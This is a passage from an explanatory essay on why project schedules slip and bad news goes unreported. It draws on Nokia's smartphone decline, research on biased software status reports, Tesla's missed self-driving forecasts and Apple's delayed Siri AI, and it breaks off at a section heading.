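Middle managers were much more afraid of their superiors and of one another. They told stories about the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and about another executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganisations forced some people to reapply for their own jobs, and Finland had few other employers of Nokia's standing. Managers who questioned another unit's progress in front of the chief executive could expect that unit to do the same to them.

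### Always a month or two away

Nokia's phone projects competed for staff and money, and one manager said that the way to win them was to promise a phone earlier than anyone else. A senior software manager who told the executives their dates were impossible found that somebody else always said yes, and then lost some responsibilities. Executives who pick whoever promises the earliest date will tend to get an unrealistic one even if nobody lies. Eliasson and Fosgerau found the same selection effect in investment proposals.

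Some people at Nokia misled their superiors. One manager described a supervisor asking for the points on a progress chart to be moved before it went to the executives. Others staged demonstrations to fake progress or hid bad results from user tests. One software unit expected to be late but said nothing, because it thought another unit would slip first and give it an extra six weeks without blame. If every unit waits like this, the official date stays in place long after the units have stopped believing it.

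The executives could not easily check what they heard, because by their own account they had no real software expertise. One software manager said a competent person could tell how much work remained just by trying a prototype.

A top manager recalled that phones came out one or two years late, but that people always talked about them as one or two months from being ready, so nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. A six-month overhaul may well be worthwhile on a phone that is really 18 months away, but if executives believe the phone is two months away, the same overhaul seems to quadruple the wait.

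Nokia's first touch-screen phone, the 5800, sold well in 2008 but was about a year and a half late. In 2009 Nokia launched the N97 to beat the iPhone. One top manager called its quality a "total fiasco", and another said the failure came as a surprise. The N8 repeatedly failed Nokia's tests and came out in 2010, a year late. Nokia appointed a new chief executive that September, and in February 2011 it agreed to use Microsoft's software instead of its own. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2013.

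Executives also ignored some warnings that did reach them. A MeeGo manager recalled warning them of a delay of at least six months, perhaps a year, and being told that the team would have to run faster. One software leader, who had already made millions of euros, was not afraid to confront the executives, but they sidelined him. A top manager later admitted that even people who understood that Symbian could not be fixed quickly found this hard to accept.

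Nokia's dates combined strategic misrepresentation with honest optimism, since middle managers promised dates they doubted and the executives largely believed them. Vuori and Huy argue that the middle managers acted more from fear than from calculation. One manager told them he had known that staying silent would hurt him more in the end, but he put off speaking up as people put off going to the dentist. If his experience is typical, punishing people for reporting problems late could make things worse by giving them something else to fear.

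### Other explanations for the decline

Symbian's old design may have hurt Nokia more than fear within the company did. Vuori and Huy reply that developers never got time to modernise Symbian because executives wanted new phones and believed the existing plan was working. Honest reports would have revealed the problem earlier, but Nokia might still have taken years to fix it.

Nokia's strategy may also help explain its decline. Samsung adopted Android and prospered, while Nokia kept its own operating system in the hope of lasting profits. Optimistic reports made that choice look safer than it was, but executives also made it because they feared that Nokia would end up only making hardware for other companies' software.

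Market share figures suggest that competition caused much of Nokia's decline. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phones sold, including simpler ones, fell from 38% to 29%. Motorola's fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%, so both lost proportionally much more. Unless managers at those companies were similarly afraid, fear is not needed to explain why an established phone maker would lose ground in those years.

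Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, was also notorious for scaring his subordinates. Drawing on a biography and press reports rather than interviews at Apple, Vuori and Huy suggest that he knew the iPhone's technology too well for his managers to mislead him. If they are right, Nokia might have gained as much from adding a few software engineers to its executive team as from having a gentler chairman.

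Everyone the researchers interviewed knew that Nokia had lost the smartphone market, which may have affected what they remembered. A manager who gave false reports may prefer to remember being afraid rather than ambitious, and an executive who set impossible dates may prefer to remember being misled. To limit this bias, the researchers asked people at different levels about the same events and pressed them for specific incidents. They also found evidence from before the collapse. A consultant's report in 2007 identified a lack of courage as a problem, and two employees' private notes from 2005 to 2007 described colleagues' fear. These documents are good evidence that people were afraid, but they cannot show how long fear delayed any phone.

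The researchers presented their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of those supported the explanation. The views of the others, almost nine in ten, are unknown.

### How often project reports are biased

Nokia had an unusually feared chairman and unusual prestige in a small country. But research on software projects elsewhere has found the same reluctance to report bad news, usually in a milder form.

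The best-known figure comes from a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, they found that project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That would make over 40% of reports too optimistic and under 20% too pessimistic.

Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, describe the same result more cautiously. The research grew out of a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, and the 60% applies to high-risk projects. The figure is therefore an estimate, not the result of checking a large set of reports against the true state of the projects. Keil and colleagues say the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

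Reports can also be wrong because the manager has misjudged the project. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (Snow and Keil, 2002) combines such misjudgement, which it calls error, with deliberate slant, which it calls bias, in a probabilistic model. For example, if a manager notices serious trouble in a project 80% of the time and, having noticed it, reports it honestly 60% of the time, the next level up hears of the trouble in 48% of cases (0.8 × 0.6). If a manager at that level also passes on bad news only 60% of the time, the executives hear of it in 29% of cases. These percentages are invented, but they show how moderate reluctance at each level can leave executives badly informed.

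Status reports seem to be most biased where accurate information would be most valuable. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information-systems professionals working on government projects, found more bias when projects were large, important and poorly controlled. MIT Sloan Management Review describes another survey, of about 250 members of state government project teams, in which people who liked taking risks or had high career ambitions were more likely to misreport. In a third survey, project managers gave more optimistic reports when the executive receiving them had more power over their careers, which fits the accounts from Nokia. All three surveys rely on people admitting to misreporting, so they may understate how common it is.

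### Why people hold back

In experiments on the mum effect, researchers usually describe an imaginary software project in trouble and ask participants whether they would report the trouble. This lets researchers change one circumstance at a time, but participants risk nothing by saying they would report it.

*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much harm would follow if nobody spoke up and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. The researchers expected people to make a series of judgements, from deciding that somebody ought to report the problem to feeling personally responsible for doing so. In the original results, people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell somebody in their chain of command.

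Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed only part of this. As before, people who thought the news ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, though only inside the organisation. But this time those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell somebody in their chain of command, and seeing wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible people felt. The researchers suggest that company scandals and new laws may have changed attitudes since the first experiment. The result suggests that managers can't rely on conscientious employees to speak up.

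In another experiment that MIT Sloan Management Review summarises, people were less likely to report a problem if it was their own fault, or if they thought there was still enough time to fix it. The second finding matters for long projects because employees can most easily justify waiting early in the project, when a warning would be most useful because there is still time to add staff or change the date.

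Much of this reluctance also exists outside software. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) drew on interviews with 40 employees. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, they were part-time business students with full-time jobs in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with their superiors. Only around half were usually comfortable speaking up.

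The 85% figure includes anyone who had ever held back, even once, so it does not measure how often people withhold warnings. It also comes from 40 business students at one American university, who are not a representative sample of employees.

The subject they most often avoided was a colleague's or supervisor's competence or performance, which 37.5% of them had kept quiet about. A capacity assessment often touches on this. An engineer who says the software will not be ready by June may also be saying that another team is slow, or that the boss made a bad plan. One Nokia manager told Vuori and Huy about not wanting a reputation for constantly criticising other people's hard work.

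NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* gives two main reasons why employees hold back: they expect to suffer for speaking up, and they doubt it would make any difference. It also cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Better protection against punishment would not help much with the second reason. At Nokia, some managers openly discussed whether to tell the executives about a problem and decided it would not improve anything.

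### When auditors check the reports

An organisation could send in auditors instead of relying on staff to volunteer bad news. Keil and colleagues studied nine software projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's funding. They interviewed 95 people, some more than once. When the researchers chose the projects, the board rated eight as "green", or routine, and one as "yellow", meaning it needed attention.

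On some projects, staff thought the auditors' questions were unfair and a waste of time, and became defensive in their reports. The auditors concluded that the staff were either dishonest or incompetent and examined them more closely, which made the staff even more defensive. The researchers did not compare these projects with similar ones that had no auditors, so audits may still improve reporting on balance. But an organisation that relies on audits can't assume that a project rated "green" is healthy.

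### Getting a warning heard

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health-insurance website, barely worked when it opened on 1 October 2013. Outside consultants had warned of many of the problems in late March, and some senior White House officials had heard about their report in April, according to press accounts that MIT Sloan Management Review cites. Some lawmakers said Congress was hearing as late as September that the project was on track. President Obama later said he would not have launched the site if he had known it wasn't going to work.

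Researchers have studied why decision-makers ignore such warnings. In one experiment, 60 students read a negative report on a project, along with information about the person who wrote it. They were more likely to consider the report relevant if they found its author credible, and less likely to ignore it if they considered it relevant. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006) describes a role-playing experiment of this kind in which the messenger's gender also affected whether decision-makers thought a warning relevant. The participants had no budget or reputation at stake in the project, so they probably found it easier to change course than a real executive would.

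A later study found that decision-makers were more likely to ignore people who were not auditors, risk managers or others with an official role in reporting problems. That puts ordinary engineers at a disadvantage, even those who know the project best. But many auditors also told the researchers that executives played down or ignored their warnings. One had tried to quantify the danger and still thought the executives did not believe it was serious.

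Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, proposed that managers are more likely to listen to a messenger they see as a partner than to one they see as an opponent. If so, auditors face a dilemma, because their official role helps them get a hearing but the close scrutiny that comes with it can make them look like opponents.

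## Tesla's dates for self-driving cars

Nokia's unrealistic dates came largely from middle managers, but Tesla's boldest dates come from its chief executive, Elon Musk. Almost every year for a decade, he has forecast that the company's cars would soon drive themselves with nobody watching the road. In March 2021, California officials asked a Tesla software director about that year's forecast and recorded the answer.

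### Ten years of forecasts

Engineers grade driving software on a scale from SAE, a standards body. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Level 4 software needs no driver within set limits, such as one city, and Level 5 software needs none anywhere. Tesla sells customers a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Musk's forecasts are about an unsupervised version, either in customers' cars or in robotaxis (driverless taxis). Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US* (2026) lists many of the dates below.

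| Forecast made | What Musk expected | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive took place |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 are complete | End of 2020 | Still Level 2 |
| January 2021 | The car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Still Level 2 |
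| July 2023 | The car drives better than a human | End of 2023 | Still Level 2 |
| January 2025 | Paid unsupervised rides in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Rides began on 22 June, with a safety monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for probably half the US population | End of 2025 | Service only in Austin and the San Francisco area |
| July 2025 | Owners use their own cars unsupervised in some areas | End of 2025 | Not available |
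| September 2025 | No safety drivers in the robotaxis | End of 2025 | Tesla was only testing cars without monitors |
| January 2026 | Driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida by early December |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Probably the last quarter of 2026 | In October Tesla moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 |
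| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla has not fully met any of the dates that have passed. It came closest in June 2025, when the Austin service opened in the promised month but with an employee in every car.

Musk's latest forecast may be hard to score. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026), he told shareholders he would be shocked if the software did not work worldwide in 2027, but added that regulators would decide where people could use it. He could therefore claim success while most countries still required a driver. A stricter milestone would state how far the car must drive without a failure and on which roads.

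Tesla's robotaxi service has recently grown fast. In May 2026, Tesla had fewer than 30 driverless cars, and Electrek saw no evidence that the service could expand quickly enough to be "widespread" in the US by December, as Musk had just predicted. Late that month, Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By mid-November it had 1,507, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), although not every registered car carries passengers. Growth in two states does not make the service widespread in the US, but a forecast based on Tesla's slow growth in the spring would also have been badly wrong.

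Tesla reported no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles between January and October, but most of those miles were driven slowly. In the federal crash reports on the robotaxis, the median speed before a collision was 1 mph, and none of the collisions happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Even Tesla's 2027 date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars applies only in the robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026).

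### What Tesla told the regulator

On 27 January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident the car will drive itself" more reliably than a human that year (Rev, *Tesla, Inc. TSLA Q4 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2021). When asked why he expected Level 5 in 2021, he cited the technical roadmap and the progress from one test version to the next. He said he drove the newest version himself and that most of his drives, even complex ones, needed no intervention. He said the remaining work was to improve reliability in rare situations until the car was 99.9999% reliable with respect to accidents.

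Six weeks later, officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, held a half-hour call with four Tesla representatives, including CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software. The California DMV (2021) later released Miguel Acosta's memo about the call. Acosta ran the department's autonomous vehicles branch. Tesla was then testing its software for city streets in 824 cars, most of them driven by employees, and the cars had covered about 153,000 miles.

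The officials asked Moore to address Musk's Level 5 forecast from an engineering perspective. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ", Acosta wrote. Tesla was at Level 2 and would need to reach one or two million miles per driver interaction to move to higher levels. Tesla's representatives said Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". They could not say whether the cars would reach Level 5 by the end of the year at that rate.

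The memo is a regulator's summary, not a transcript, and the DMV withheld part of it. Tesla also had a reason to give the regulator a modest forecast, because it would have needed permits to put Level 3 or higher software on California's roads, just as it had a reason to give investors a bold one. A Tesla lawyer had already told the DMV in December 2020 that the finished city-streets feature would stay at Level 2. In *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, Electrek found no contradiction with Musk's promises, since Tesla could add a more capable feature later, but thought the company was trying to avoid regulation.

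The memo also does not record what Moore had told Musk. If Moore had said nothing, this would be an example of the mum effect. If Musk had heard him and carried on, it would be an example of the deaf effect. The memo is most useful for its figure for the required reliability, which can be used to check what an extrapolation would have implied.

### Extrapolating to a million miles

In an invented example, a car averages 100 miles between failures that require a human to take over, and engineers double that distance every three months. The time needed to get from the present distance D to a required distance R is T × log₂(R/D), where T is the doubling time. Going from 100 miles to a million takes 13.3 doublings, or about 40 months. If Tesla had started at 100 miles at the time of the DMV call, it would have had to double the distance about every three weeks to reach a million by the end of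 2021.

The table gives the wait in months for four requirements. In the last column, the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before.

| Required miles between failures | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 6 months | 3 months, then slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 23 | 40 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 35 | 60 | 48 |
| 1 million | 40 | 47 | 80 | 77 |
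| 2 million | 43 | 50 | 86 | 87 |

Whether Tesla needed one million miles or two makes little difference to the date, because two million takes only one more doubling. The doubling time matters much more, because any error in it is repeated over about 13 doublings. An error of two weeks moves the date by more than six months. A forecaster who knows only that the doubling time is between three and six months should give a range of 40 to 80 months.

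The slowing case is the most misleading. Engineers tend to fix the common failures first, and the rarer ones take more driving to find, so some slowing is likely. After four doublings, the slowing project is only two months behind the steady one, a gap that ordinary noise could hide, but by a million miles it is three years behind.

Personal experience is a poor guide to how much more reliable a self-driving car must become. If failures come at random, a car that fails every 15 miles on average will complete about half of its ten-mile drives without one. Musk's report that most drives needed no intervention was therefore compatible with software tens of thousands of times less reliable than Moore's figure. At 10,000 miles between failures, a typical owner might see one failure a year and think the car was finished, but a million such cars would have about a million failures a year.

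Tesla had also logged too few miles to measure reliability at that level. A car that fails once per million miles on average has an 86% chance of driving 153,000 miles, the pilot's total, without a failure, but one that fails five times as often still has a 47% chance.

None of this explains why Musk's dates were always too early. A forecaster whose doubling time is slightly wrong should sometimes predict dates that are too late. If the true doubling time in the example were two and a half months instead of three, the car would be ready seven months before the predicted date.

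### Belief, money and ambition

When the memo came out, Electrek's *Tesla is more cautious about Full Self-Driving timeline with regulators* argued that Musk probably believed his dates and that Tesla just couldn't meet them. Tesla's explanation to the DMV, that he was extrapolating, supports this, since people can extrapolate sincerely and still be wrong. Musk also admitted in 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be again, which fits the planning fallacy. But his sincerity becomes harder to believe as he misses more dates. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he was "99% confident" about the following year, but his record does not justify anything like that confidence.

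The dates were also worth a lot of money. Right after making the 2021 forecast, Musk used it to justify Tesla's share price. He argued that if Tesla sold $50 billion worth of cars and self-driving made each twice as useful, it might earn another $50 billion in nearly pure profit, which would be worth $1 trillion at 20 times earnings. Tesla had already raised more than $2 billion in 2019 after Musk's robotaxi predictions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*. By December 2026 investors valued the company at $1.68 trillion, about 196 times its expected 2027 earnings, and Ehsan attributes much of that value to autonomy.

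Buyers had reason to care about the dates as well, because Tesla sold them Full Self-Driving years before it could deliver what the name described. The supervised product has since become popular, and more than 75% of Tesla's new cars in North America came with a subscription to it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car, data shows* (2026). Some of those customers are presumably paying for what the software already does.

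A motive does not prove strategic misrepresentation, and nobody has published a later date that Musk privately expected. Tesla's conduct in California provides some indirect evidence of misrepresentation. A company needs documented test miles there to get a driverless taxi permit, but Tesla logged none between 2020 and 2025 and only 562 since 2016, CBT News reported. During part of that time, Musk repeatedly described a driverless service in the state as months away (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). Tesla was testing elsewhere, so the lack of test miles in California casts little doubt on its plans for Texas, but it is hard to reconcile with a serious plan for California.

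Musk may also have meant the dates as targets to make people work faster. The students Buehler and colleagues studied finished sooner when they had a shorter deadline, and Musk has set such targets in manufacturing. In 2017 he announced a goal of making 5,000 cars a week, although factory staff had suggested to him that it was unreasonable, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021). But a manager can set a hard target without telling customers to expect the result. If the 2021 date was a target for the software team, its director would probably have defended it as ambitious rather than described it as out of line with engineering reality.

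Extrapolation is enough to explain the 2021 forecast, but it cannot explain why Musk was still giving near-certain one-year forecasts after a decade of misses. The most likely reason is that confident dates helped Tesla far more than missed dates hurt it, which would be true whether or not he believed his forecasts.

### Courts and regulators

Tesla investors sued, arguing that Musk had misled them about the technology in statements made between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that many of the statements were "corporate puffery" or forward-looking and that the investors had not shown "deliberate recklessness" (Hawkins, 2024). The judge also rejected the argument that Musk, as a hands-on manager, must have known more than he said, and did not accept his profit of nearly $34 billion from share sales as proof of bad faith (Insurance Journal, 2024).

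On appeal, the investors argued that Musk had needed a high share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*). The appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and refused to rehear the case in January 2026. It had found that the investors failed to allege either falsity or intent (Mealey's, 2026, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*). The court ruled only on the complaint and did not find that the forecasts were reasonable. The case never reached a trial, where Tesla's internal estimates might have come out.

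Tesla fared worse over its claims about what its cars could already do. Its website told drivers to supervise the system, but in 2021 it also advertised software "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" with no action from the person in the driver's seat. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and unlawful. Electrek (2026) reported that the judge in the case wrote of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name, and it avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

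Tesla buyers are suing the company in a separate class action. In March 2026 Tesla asked the appeals court to undo the case's class status, arguing that the plaintiff had not shown that buyers saw the disputed statements, according to *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim* (Mealey's, 2026).

### Waymo and the difference between late and impossible

Cars could already drive themselves in January 2021, though someone who watched only Tesla miss its dates might have concluded otherwise. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area three months earlier. It then added cities one at a time. By October 2026 it had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 15 US markets and was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026).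 Its cars had driven 270 million miles on their own, compared with nearly two million for Tesla's robotaxis by the end of September.

Waymo's cars drive within set zones and use laser sensors as well as cameras, while Musk promised a car that would work anywhere with cameras alone. Waymo's success therefore showed that Level 4 was possible, but not that Tesla's cheaper method would work or that any company was close to Level 5.

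Waymo's expansion is still useful as an outside view. The market leader took six years to get from its first public driverless rides to 15 American markets, so anyone forecasting "everywhere on Earth next year" needs a very good reason to expect Tesla to expand so much faster. There is some evidence that Tesla can spread faster once it has started. Its Austin zone grew from about 20 square miles to 690 in under 18 months and is now about 4.6 times the size of Waymo's there, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

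Tesla has meanwhile moved towards Waymo's approach. In April 2026 Musk said that customers' cars would get unsupervised driving gradually, as Tesla confirmed that each area was safe, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). He also said that cars with Tesla's older computer (Hardware 3) could not drive unsupervised, because it has an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. Some owners of those cars had paid for Full Self-Driving up to seven years earlier, and their cars will never drive unsupervised unless Tesla replaces the computer and all the cameras.

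## Apple's delayed Siri

Apple had a reputation for promoting products only when they were ready to ship. It made an exception in June 2024 for a new version of Siri, its voice assistant. Apple advertised the new features for months, postponed them in March 2025 and released them in September 2026. Leaks to journalists, interviews with executives and a lawsuit by investors have revealed a good deal about what people inside the company knew, though these accounts don't always agree.

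### From announcement to release

Apple (2024) announced the features at its annual developers' conference as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. Siri would draw on the user's own messages, emails and files, understand what was on the screen, and carry out tasks within and across apps. A user could ask "When is Mom's flight landing?" and Siri would find the flight details and look up the arrival time. Apple said the first AI tools would arrive that autumn and others "over the course of the next year", which made the new Siri due by about June 2025.

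The National Pension Service, a South Korean pension fund, leads the investors suing Apple. Its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) documents the advertising campaign. In September 2024 Apple launched the iPhone 16 as "built for Apple Intelligence", with only minor design changes. On the day pre-orders opened, it began running a commercial in which the actor Bella Ramsey used Siri to recall the name of someone Ramsey had met a month earlier. Apple released its first AI tools in late October. They did not include the new Siri, but Apple's website showed it in pictures under the words "Available now". On 30 January 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that the more capable Siri would be "coming over the next several months".

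Five weeks later, on 7 March, Apple said the work was taking longer than it had thought and that it expected to deliver the features "in the coming year". It withdrew the commercial the same day. In June it confirmed that it meant 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025). Observers then expected the features in an iPhone update called iOS 26.4, but by February 2026 Bloomberg was reporting that they would not be ready for that update either, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026).

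The new assistant, now called Siri AI, came out on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27. Gizmodo reported that it worked only in English at first, with five more languages to follow in October. Apple released it as a beta, a version still in testing, and gave no date for a finished one, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*. Apple (2026) had said in June that iPhone and iPad users in the European Union and everyone in China would have to wait.

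Siri AI includes what Apple promised in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. It runs on the iPhone 16, so people who bought that phone for the new Siri got it about two years later. The Telegraph India's *Hello SirI AI* describes a six-day test of an early version. When asked what a contact had ordered to drink on a recent evening, Siri found the answer in a group chat. Such anecdotes are encouraging, but they don't show how often Siri succeeds.

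### What people inside Apple knew

Apple showed the new Siri in a video in June 2024. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company had only "a barely working prototype" at the time, according to TechSpot. The investors' complaint cites a second leak, from a former employee who told The Information that members of the Siri team were surprised by the video because they had never seen working versions of the features. The team was reportedly still arguing over whether to build Siri on one AI model or two.

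Apple's executives have denied that the video was fake. "We were filming real working software", the software chief, Craig Federighi, told the Wall Street Journal, as MacRumors (2025) reported. In heise's *Apple software boss* (2025), Federighi says a first version was ready just before the conference, and Apple was very confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. After months of further work, Apple found that the design could not reach the quality customers expected and moved to a second one.

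Bloomberg's account and Federighi's could both be true. If the software answered the filmed questions correctly but was unreliable on others, a presenter could call it "real working software" and an engineer could call it a barely working prototype. The former employee's story is harder to reconcile with Federighi's, although Apple is large enough that some of the Siri team may not have seen the first version.

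The complaint also cites the account of an anonymous senior engineer who joined the work in September 2024 and learned that the software was still a proof of concept. Staff worked late, at weekends and through holidays, but in December the software still had only a 50/50 chance of working on test phones. Federighi and other leaders tried it around December or January and concluded that they could not release it. The engineer then tested the features Apple had promoted and found that some worked one day and failed the next.

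Lawyers chose these allegations to help their case, and the engineer's account of June 2024 is second-hand. Cook gave his "next several months" forecast at the end of January. If Apple's leaders had already decided that the software was unfit for release, his forecast is hard to explain as optimism. But the engineer gave only approximate dates, and Cult of Mac puts the decision to change designs in March. Bloomberg reported that engineers had been racing to fix bugs since mid-February, which suggests that Apple still hoped to ship the first version then.

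Honest optimism is a better explanation for the June 2024 forecast. Apple had a motive to exaggerate, since investors worried that it was behind in AI and Cook was calling the new tools a "compelling" reason to buy a new phone. But nobody has published a later date that its executives privately expected. The "Available now" on Apple's website was a different kind of error, because it described the present. The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body concluded in April 2025 that the page gave the false impression that the iPhone 16 had launched with the updated Siri.

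### Right two-thirds to 80% of the time

Bloomberg obtained a leaked account of a meeting that Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, held for the whole Siri staff shortly after the delay. Walker called the delays "ugly" and "embarrassing", and said that showing the features in public before they were finished had made matters worse. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg passage reporting that the technology worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time". The New York Times later reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Siri had been wrong on almost a third of requests in testing. The two reports may describe the same tests, and neither describes how hard the requests were.

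A rate like that can come from parts that each work well, because small risks compound within a single request as they do in a project plan. To answer the question about Mom's flight, Siri has to do roughly six things:

1. understand what the user wants
2. work out which contact is Mom
3. find the message about the flight
4. read the right flight number and date from it
5. fetch the live arrival time
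6. report it correctly

If a task has six steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74%. Both numbers are invented, but the result falls within Walker's range. An engineer who works on only one step sees it succeed 19 times in 20 and may reasonably think the product is nearly finished.

| Steps in the request | Each step works 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
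|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.0% |

For the six-step request to work 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Engineers would need to cut failures at every step about thirtyfold, which is a large improvement to plan for between a June announcement and a December release. Walker compared the project to a swim to Hawaii in which the team had set a world record for distance but hadn't reached the islands.

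Failures are rarely independent in practice. If one badly worded email confuses several steps at once, the failures are concentrated in fewer requests, and more requests succeed than the table suggests. Software can also check its work and try again. But some failures are worse than others. An assistant that finds no flight wastes a few seconds, while one that picks the wrong flight gives a believable arrival time and sends the user to the airport at the wrong hour.

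### Why a demonstration proves so little

At the same meeting, Walker showed the staff some of the features working. He had Siri find a driver's licence among his photos and insert content into an email, according to heise's *Siri meeting at Apple*. The staff also heard at the meeting that Siri failed on at least one request in five.

A successful demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but customers need to know how often it will. A recorded demonstration is even less informative because the company can choose its best take. In the June 2024 video, an Apple director asked Siri about her mother's flight, their lunch plan and the journey time. If Siri had a two-thirds chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all three right in about 30% of takes, and ten takes would give a 97% chance of at least one perfect one. Nobody has said how many takes Apple needed, but viewers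 could not have told from the video whether Siri worked two-thirds of the time or almost always.

The presenter also chooses the questions and the data. A phone prepared for filming might hold a single message about a flight, while a real one might also hold two cancelled bookings and last year's trip. A demonstration is therefore much better evidence when outsiders ask their own questions. Willison (2025) noted in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* that John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, sorted the company's AI features by whether Apple had demonstrated them to journalists. According to Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features*, Federighi said in June 2025 that both the first and the second design worked, but he offered no demonstration of either.

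### A quality check that changed the plan

Apple did eventually listen to bad news. Bloomberg reported that before the delay, Federighi and other executives had voiced strong concerns that the features didn't work properly, or as advertised, when they tried them. They had the software on their own phones, so they didn't have to rely on progress reports that several layers of managers might have softened. Nokia's executives lacked the expertise to check for themselves.

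Citi responded to the delay by cutting its forecast for 2025 iPhone sales growth from 5% to 2%. Walker told staff that competitors might have launched the features "in this state or worse", so Apple could probably have found an excuse to release them. He also said that people who had used the test versions had probably wondered whether the features were ready, and that some might be relieved by the delay.

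But by the engineer's account, Apple first tested the software on phones about six months after announcing it and three months after the iPhone 16 went on sale. If the executives had tried the software on their own phones in the spring of 2024, they could have moved the date without telling anyone.

Some of Apple's staff then became too pessimistic. In March 2025, people in its AI division told Bloomberg that Apple would have to rebuild Siri and that the promised features would not arrive until 2027. They were right about the rebuilding. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri that month, later said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). But the features arrived in 2026, though only in beta. Apple had agreed in January that year to base its next models on Google's Gemini, which the staff who predicted 2027 probably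 hadn't expected.

### Lawsuits and a change of leadership

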